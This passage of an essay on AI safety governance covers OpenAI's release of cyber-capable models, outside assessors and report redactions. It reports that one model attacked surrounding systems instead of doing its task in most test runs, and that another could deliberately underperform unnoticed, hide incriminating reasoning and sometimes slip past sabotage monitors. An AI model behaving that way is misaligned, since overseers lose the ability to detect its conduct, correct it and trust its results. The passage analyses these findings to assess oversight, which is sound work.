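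Real attempts are not independent, and other filters might catch those that get past the model's own refusals. Still, a determined attacker has time for many more than eight attempts, so those filters matter a great deal. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. By the rule of three, it would take 300 trials without an attempted attack to show with 95% confidence that Astra would attempt one less than 1% of the time.

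On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed an important weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI argued in its defence that the evidence came mainly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

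That defence is only partly convincing. It rests partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, some of that difference could be misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs methods that do not depend on the chain of thought, but it released the model before it had them.

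The company was also still applying its existing framework, although it had said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. If OpenAI had waited for the new version, the public could have seen the standard before the company applied it. OpenAI's case for proceeding was partly that defenders could use Astra to find and repair flaws, though it initially offered the most advanced work to only a few of them.

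In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Each model compromised a well-protected simulated company network in every run it completed, without human help. Sol had never compromised it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which would deter few attackers.

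The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating. A real company might be harder to attack, because no one was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the results are strong evidence that OpenAI was right about the danger. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not test OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were sufficient, which its decision to release depended on.

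### Outside assessors and redactions

Both companies have since let outsiders check more of their work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

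OpenAI followed in mid-November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, each with an agreed scope, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a company were about to release the model being assessed. The insurer would be in a similar position if a customer's auditor found that it wrongly denied 3% of claims but had to wait to report this until after the customer had renewed the contract.

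METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews and saw internal data that no outsider had been able to examine in such detail. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

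Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern in a report about how to make AI research faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence was redacted and to list the kinds it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

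The policy is stricter about the formal reviews of risk reports that it requires. Reviewers must receive a version redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights demand it. They must also comment publicly on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, though they may not publish confidential details. This would improve the evidence available to reviewers more than the evidence available to the public.

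A government could review evidence that should be kept from competitors. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. METR also differs from bank examiners, who work for a supervisor that can order a bank to change its conduct, because METR can only publish and advise. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Auditors under the Illinois law will have a legal right of access, although a developer that dislikes their report could presumably hire a different firm the following year.
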